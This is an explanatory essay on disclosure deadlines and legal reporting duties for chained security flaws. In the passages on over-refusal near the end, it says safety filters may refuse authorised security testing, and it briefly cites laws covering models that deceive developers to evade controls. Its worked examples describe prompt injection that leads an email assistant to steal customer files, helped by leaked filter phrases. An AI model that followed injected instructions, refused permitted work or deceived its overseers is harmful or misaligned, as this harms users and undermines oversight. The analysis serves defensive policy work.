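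When the numbers leaked, PHP did not release the fix immediately, because distributors were still packaging it and many users would therefore have had no easy way to install it (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

A forum user who helped spread the news did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard broke it knowingly, and Lorenc later argued that reports of attacks justified protecting its customers early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, concluded that those reports did not hold up. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, before any leak.

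If Arghire is right, the embargo was already protecting people less than its members believed. That strengthens the case for releasing the fix to everyone earlier, but not for letting a single distributor release it first. Chainguard's release let any attacker study the fix while other distributors' customers waited for it. In the invented chain, a tool maker who updated its own customers early would expose users of every similar connector in the same way.

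### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew on the PHP response for a plan that it published on 21 October in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. It is meant for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways round it.
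2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors, hosting companies and firewall makers, get early notice.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included CISA and several White House offices.
4. Once the fix and the dates are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

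How early an organisation is told depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to respond and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. They reconsider the dates if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it or slow repairs put users at greater risk.

OpenAI is still asking for advice on how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak. This is difficult because the risk rises with each organisation told. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation that knows about a flaw has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 6% for the three owners of the invented chain, 45% for 30 organisations and 87% for 100. Any other fixed chance per organisation would add up in a similar way. Stage four should therefore be short and include only those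 who need the time.

Stage two suits the invented chain well, because the accounting firm needs only minutes to act and could be told late if there were no attacks. The rule about who decides is a poor fit, because PHP's maintainers had authority over the fix, while none of the chain's three owners has authority over the others. The tool maker is the best choice to set the public date, since its update is the one outsiders can study. A coordinator should settle disputes.

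### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

A deadline stops a vendor from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Anthropic has allowed 90 days for flaws that its models find in other organisations' software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* confirms press reports of a cut to 30 days, which applies only to severe flaws reported from 1 January 2027.

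| Type of flaw | Deadline from 2027 | Extension if the maintainer is making progress |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or High | 30 days | 14 days |
| All others | 45 days | 14 days |
| Any flaw that attackers are using | 7 days | 7 days |

If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator. It generally waits 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

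The main argument for shorter deadlines is that attackers now have AI tools too. Three organisations reported the cause of the worse PHP flaw within two weeks of each other. Calif used an OpenAI model, so its discovery was not entirely separate from OpenAI's, but Wiz's discovery was separate from both. If three defenders can find the same flaw that quickly, an attacker may have found it too, and a long embargo would then mainly keep users from learning about it.

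The same case also shows how a short deadline could make a flaw public before it is fixed. PHP took 71 days to release a fix after Calif's report. Under Anthropic's new deadlines, details of a critical flaw reported on 11 August would become public on 10 September, or on 24 September with an extension. Even the later date is almost four weeks before PHP's fix was ready. Anthropic may allow more time for exceptionally complex repairs, and it presumably would have done so here, but maintainers can't count on an exception.

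Many maintainers are already behind on patching. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the final share will be higher. Still, strict 30-day and 45-day deadlines could make thousands of unpatched flaws public.

Anthropic may not enforce its deadlines strictly. Earlier in 2026, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and another 168 that would reach it within a month. Withholding unfixed flaws may have been safer, but a deadline that the finder often ignores puts little pressure on a vendor.

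### The deadline for a low-scored link

If Anthropic reported vLLM's address leak, rated Medium, and the overflow, rated High, on the same day in 2027, the deadline would be 45 days for the leak and 30 days for the overflow. For up to 15 days, attackers could know about the overflow while servers still revealed the address needed to exploit it. The gap would be the same if the overflow were rated Critical, because Anthropic gives Critical and High flaws the same deadline.

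If every link were given its partner's deadline, nearly every reporter would soon claim the shorter period, and maintainers could not tell which repairs were urgent. The shorter deadline may also be unnecessary. If customers have installed a complete fix for the overflow by the thirtieth day, the leak no longer helps that attack, and the leak's maintainer can safely take the full 45 days.

A link should get the shorter deadline when someone has shown that the two flaws work together and the partner flaw is unlikely to be completely fixed by its own deadline. Prompt injection always meets the second condition. So if the prompt injection in the invented chain counts as critical, the connector's folder problem should get 30 days, even with a medium score. Fixing the folder problem is also the quickest complete repair that protects every customer, so there is little reason to wait.

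The shorter deadline should run from the day the link's owner learns of the combination. Suppose the tool maker receives a medium-severity report on 1 February 2027, with a deadline of 18 March. On 10 February, a researcher shows the tool maker that the flaw completes a serious attack. Thirty days from then is 12 March, so the deadline becomes six days earlier. If the researcher instead shows this on 1 March, the shorter deadline would fall on 31 March, so the original deadline still applies.

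A change of six days is small, and the link's deadline usually depends less on its severity rating than on whether anyone accepts the report. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, which changes the deadline by at most 15 days under the new rules. But a vendor that closes a report as harmless may never fix the flaw.

This rule requires someone to tell the link's owner about a flaw in another company's product while that flaw is still secret. The other company might object. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI reserves the right, in certain circumstances, to share a flaw with appropriate third parties without the vendor's consent. Other finders could adopt a narrow version for chains and tell the link's owner only what kind of flaw the other one is and when its details will become public.

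### How much to publish

Customers can't protect themselves from a combination they have never heard of. If the tool maker says only that its connector sometimes opened the wrong folder, a customer will see no reason to hurry, or to check whether the assistant can send email. Silence also lets rumours spread. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, found that leaked accounts of the problem were right about its severity but wrong about most of the details, and left out the temporary measure that would have helped.

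Attackers also read advisories. Explaining how two flaws combine saves them from having to work that out, and AI can do much of the remaining work of an attack. Many users will still be exposed when attackers read the explanation. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a Cisco Talos estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched. A detailed advisory does little for the people who run those systems unless it includes a defence that works without the patch.

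However, withholding details protects less than it used to. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an attack much faster than before. Once the tool maker has released its update, a vague advisory will hide the folder problem mainly from customers. The patch reveals much less about flaws in other companies' products, so withholding those details still makes sense.

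FIRST's advice to name only the type of flaw that attackers combine with the one being disclosed is a useful compromise. The tool maker could warn that the folder problem is more serious if an assistant reads documents from strangers and can send data out. Customers would then know which settings to check. Attackers would learn little, because they already try prompt injection on any product that reads strangers' text, and the warning wouldn't identify the model, the wording or the accounting firm.

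The compromise works badly when a type has only one likely member. If vLLM's developers had named "memory corruption in a video decoder" before a fix was available, they would have effectively identified FFmpeg. "Memory corruption" alone would have been enough. The owners can name the specific flaws once they have all released fixes and customers have had time to install them. Anthropic's wait of 30 days after a patch would be a reasonable default.

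On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public, but they named no algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods either.

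People could still act on the statement, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. The companies said the US government's newer post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are unaffected, and they urged everyone to switch to them. They plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The accounting firm couldn't use an announcement this vague, because it wouldn't know whether to change its email setting, update the connector or replace the model.

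The lack of detail also caused problems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures was affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. An organisation with hundreds of systems also can't tell which ones to switch first.

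Withholding the names was probably right, because the flaws are so widespread and have no quick patch. It gives defenders time, but nobody knows how much. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. If another laboratory finds the same weaknesses and publishes or uses them, withholding the names will have helped only those who switched in time.

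## When the law requires a report

Most deadlines in coordinated disclosure are voluntary, but the law sometimes requires a company to tell a government about a flaw or an incident, in some cases within 24 hours. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, one trigger for a report is a vulnerability that attackers have used. The EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York require a report after an incident, which nearly always means that someone has already been harmed.

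In the email assistant example, automatic replies leak which phrase the filter blocked (flaw A), which raises the success rate of a file-stealing prompt injection (flaw B) from 5% to 60%. Suppose an attacker has used both flaws to steal a file of customers' names and bank details. To bring in as many laws as possible, suppose also that the assistant's maker is one of the largest AI developers, built the model itself, and sells the assistant in the EU as a program that customers install.

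| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of devices and software sold in the EU | A vulnerability that attackers have exploited, or a severe security incident | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours and details in 72; final report 14 days after a fix, or within a month for an incident | 11 September 2026 |
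| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | A national authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026, but with little effect before 2 December 2027 |
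| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | A state office | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

### Vulnerabilities that attackers have used

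Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duties start earlier and cover products already on the market. Manufacturers file each report once, through a platform run by ENISA. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations supporting open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in development.

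The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires a manufacturer to report "any actively exploited vulnerability" it becomes aware of in its product. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and sets no minimum severity score.

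Flaw B clearly qualifies. Flaw A probably does too, because the attacker used the leaked phrases to reword the message, and the definition does not require a flaw to do harm by itself. The Act therefore handles amplifiers better than CVSS, which would score A at 0, but only once an attacker has used one. The company also has to notice A's role. Investigators who find a hidden instruction in an email may report the injection without learning that the automatic reply helped the attacker write it.

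The theft could also count as a severe incident. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a guide to the Act, this category includes incidents "capable of" harming a product's ability to protect data, as well as those that do harm it. That wording may cover some failed attacks, but not a flaw that nobody has attacked.

Whether the Act applies can depend on how a company delivers its product. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026. Under this guidance, the Act covers an app that a customer downloads, but not software that the customer only accesses remotely. It also covers remote processing that an installed product needs to work, so it would probably cover the model behind the email assistant. If the company offered the same assistant only through a website, the Act might not require it to report the same theft.

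In the invented chain with three owners, the tool maker would have to report an attack on the accounting firm because customers install its connector. The firm is only a user, so it would not have to report, and the model developer may be exempt because it offers its model over the internet. The authorities could then receive a report that describes a connector opening the wrong folders but omits the hidden instructions and unapproved emails that made the problem serious.

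If researchers demonstrate the attack on the email assistant and nobody else uses it, the company has no duty to report. Sorena, a compliance firm, cites the Commission's answer that flaws found in good-faith testing don't have to be reported unless there is evidence of malicious exploitation. The researchers or the company could still report voluntarily. According to Sorena's *FAQ item index*, anyone may notify the authorities of vulnerabilities and near misses, but the national response team may deal with mandatory reports first.

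From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to deal with vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, in proportion to the risk. The European Commission says in its FAQ that this does not mean patching everything. The maker of a router that contains a faulty library but never calls the faulty functions may just document the flaw. In its smart home hub example, the Commission counts the other devices an attacker could reach through the hub as part of the risk. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that knew about flaw B could not fairly dismiss flaw A as harmless.

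### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a report after a "serious incident", currently defined as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

- Someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
- Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption.
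- Someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
- Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The stolen bank details could fall under the third category, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The definition has no category for a flaw that could lead to such harm but has not done so.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, to report serious incidents. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the date for Article 73. But it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly. A provider could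 therefore argue that the duty exists but does not yet apply to any system. An ordinary email assistant would probably not be high-risk anyway.

The duty in Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. According to the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the article on fines for these providers followed a year later. Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the law sets no exact number of days. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, gives signatories more precise deadlines: 2 days for harm to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. If the theft of the customer file counted as a serious cybersecurity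 breach, the company would have 5 days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

Of these regimes, the code most clearly requires the information needed to report a chain. A signatory must describe the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident and provide a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the factors that contributed to the model's output and any way someone bypassed the safeguards. Flaw A belongs in that analysis, but the initial report need not include it. Signatories must add what they have learned at least every four weeks and submit the complete report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An amplifier that still exists in another product could therefore go unmentioned for months.

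The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not trigger a report by itself, but a report on a serious incident should include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it. The researchers' demonstration would therefore create no duty to report an incident. Signatories should still notice it, because they also agree to look for relevant information in research papers and incident databases.

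### How much of the harm an amplifier has to cause

A company investigating the theft will want to know whether flaw A caused it. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 addresses a similar question. It counts an AI system as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, even if the link is indirect. In an example described by Latham & Watkins, a provider must report an incident in which its AI system gives an incorrect medical analysis and a patient is harmed only after a clinician acts on it.

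The test applies to the AI system as a whole, so the theft easily meets it. It is harder to apply to each flaw separately when one of them is an amplifier. With both flaws present, 60 of every 100 attempts succeed, and about 5 of those would have succeeded anyway.

Share of successful attacks that needed flaw A = (60 − 5) / 60 = 92%

This assumes that the leak never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked. Investigators could then conclude that A probably made the difference in this theft, even if they could not prove it. An amplifier that raised the success rate from 50% to 60% would make the difference in only 17% of successful attacks. A report limited to probable causes would leave that amplifier out, although fixing it would prevent those attacks. Investigators should therefore list any flaw that an attacker used and state how much they think it contributed.

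### California and New York

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the critical safety incidents they must report. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if either results in death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if no harm results, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

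A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of one customer file falls far short of that, and the assistant followed a stranger's instructions rather than deceiving its developer. California's SB 53 would therefore require no report about the leak, the injection or the theft. The law would apply to a chain of minor flaws only if the chain contributed to a disaster.

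New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, the amendment brings the law closer to California's and delays enforcement to 1 January 2027. The main remaining difference in reporting is speed. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York gives developers 72 hours and requires a report if they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days and requires a report only if an incident has definitely occurred. New York's wording helps when the evidence of harm is incomplete, but it does not cover harm that has not yet happened.

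Neither state requires a report to list the flaws that contributed to an incident. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a New York report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California asks for much the same. A developer could use the description to explain a chain of flaws, but could also comply with a sentence about the damage. Members of the public can submit reports in both states. California's law exempts reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature. This protects secrets, but the makers of similar products may never see the reports.

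### The same attack under each law

The table below shows the duties that would apply to the email assistant in December 2026. The last column assumes that the company has received the researchers' report and that there is no sign of a real attack.

| Law | Flaw A, the leak | Flaw B, the injection | The theft | Researchers showed the chain, but nobody used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably, if the company knows the attacker used it | Yes | Probably, as a severe incident | No duty |
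| AI Act, Article 55 and the code | Only as a contributing factor | Only as part of the root cause | Yes, if serious enough | No duty |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No, not a high-risk system | No duty |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January | No | No | No, far below the threshold | No duty |

The EU's data protection law would normally also require the organisation responsible for the stolen data to report the theft to a data protection authority within 72 hours. That report covers the people affected and the likely consequences, so it may contain little about how two flaws combined.

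### Databases of incidents and near misses

Voluntary schemes accept a wider range of events. The AI Incident Database publicly collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Most come from news reports, but anyone can submit one. The theft would qualify once someone had written about it publicly, but flaw A would appear only if the published account mentioned it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has proposed a common reporting framework so that countries can compare incidents, and the European Commission wants reports under the AI Act to align with it where possible. The OECD's definition of an incident covers a series of events as well as a single one. It calls events that could plausibly lead to an incident "AI hazards", which fits the researchers' demonstration better than any term in the four laws.

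MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme lets organisations exchange anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems. It is connected to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, which presents each case study as a sequence of steps. Of the three approaches, this comes closest to recording a chain. A case study could show that the attacker first learned how the filter worked and then injected instructions. But a step describes what an attacker did, which is not always the same as the flaw that allowed it, and the sequence does not give B's success rate with and without A.

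A submitter can describe several flaws in a written account, but software cannot reliably search these accounts for every flaw that makes prompt injection easier. Adding the "enables" entry proposed for vulnerability records would let an incident database connect a flaw to later attacks on other products. The databases would still be incomplete, because companies have little reason to report embarrassing near misses voluntarily.

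### Whether the duty should wait for harm

Requiring a report only after an attack keeps the duty clear. A company can usually establish that someone stole a file, but analysts may reasonably disagree about whether a leak could help a future attack. It also limits the number of reports. If the law had required open-source maintainers to notify a government within 24 hours about each of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported to them, they would have had less time to write patches, and officials would have struggled to find the urgent cases.

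There is also a security argument for requiring reports only of exploited flaws. When attackers are already using a flaw, telling a government reveals it to few people who could do further damage. Reporting unexploited flaws would carry the risk that Katie Moussouris saw in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Even for exploited flaws, the Cyber Resilience Act lets a national response team delay sharing a report with other countries on justified cybersecurity grounds. The European Commission's guidance page on the reporting duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*, describes this as an exception.

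The drawback is that authorities learn about an amplifier only after it has helped someone do harm. A company may have known about flaw A for a year and lawfully closed the report as harmless. By the time of the theft, the engineers who read that report may have left.

An amplifier makes failed attacks rarer, so they provide less warning before an attack succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − *p*) / *p*, which falls as *p* rises.

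Without flaw A: 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 failures

With flaw A: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.7 failures

A company that watched for repeated failures would have a good chance of noticing an attacker who had only B, but an attacker who also had A would often succeed on the first attempt. A duty to report near misses would therefore give the least warning about the strongest amplifiers, unless it also covered demonstrations by researchers.

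On balance, attacks and harm are reasonable triggers for reports due within hours or days. Lawmakers could most easily improve what those reports must contain. A mandatory report should list every flaw the attacker is known to have used, including those with low scores, and identify which remain open. Companies should also have to keep the flaw reports they decline, so that investigators can search them after an attack. The code of practice already notes that information leading up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten, and it calls for signatories to keep what they gather for at least five years. Extending this to declined flaw reports would not give regulators any more reports to review.

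It is harder to decide whether the law should require a report when someone has demonstrated a chain of vulnerabilities and the company hasn't repaired it. A duty to report that started later, perhaps when the finder's disclosure deadline passes, would avoid most of the flood of reports. But the law would have to define a successful demonstration, and companies would have a reason to dispute every demonstration.

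### State bills and the people who find chains

Since none of these laws requires a report before an attack, early warning depends on researchers. They increasingly use AI models to find and test flaws, and state laws aimed at AI developers may make that harder. In August, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures from seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten protects authorised, good-faith research that uses a frontier model, although they don't regulate security researchers or make them liable for anything.

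Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, expects the measures to hinder authorised security testing indirectly. They generally require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. This gives developers another reason to make their models refuse any request that resembles hacking, and most of the measures give them no reason to check whether the user has permission. Michigan's pending bill, for example, refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", wording that fits both a criminal's use of a model and an authorised tester's.

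One objection is that the thresholds are too high to matter. Michigan's is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test comes near that. Disclose.io accepts this reading of the text but argues that developers restrict the capability that could lead to a disaster. It presents the effect as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted these bills, so it is hard to say how many refusals the laws would add.

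A cautious filter would probably hinder research on combinations more than most other research. Measuring flaw A's effect involves repeated attempts to steal a file, which look like an attack, while a request to explain one error message looks harmless. The filter could therefore let researchers find individual flaws but stop them from showing how the flaws combine.

Connecticut's law offers a partial remedy by defining a cyberattack as access that damages data or a system and is either unauthorised or exceeds the authorisation given. An authorised test therefore falls outside the risk that developers must plan for. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but notes that it is not a safe harbour, because a developer may still treat the test as misuse and block it.
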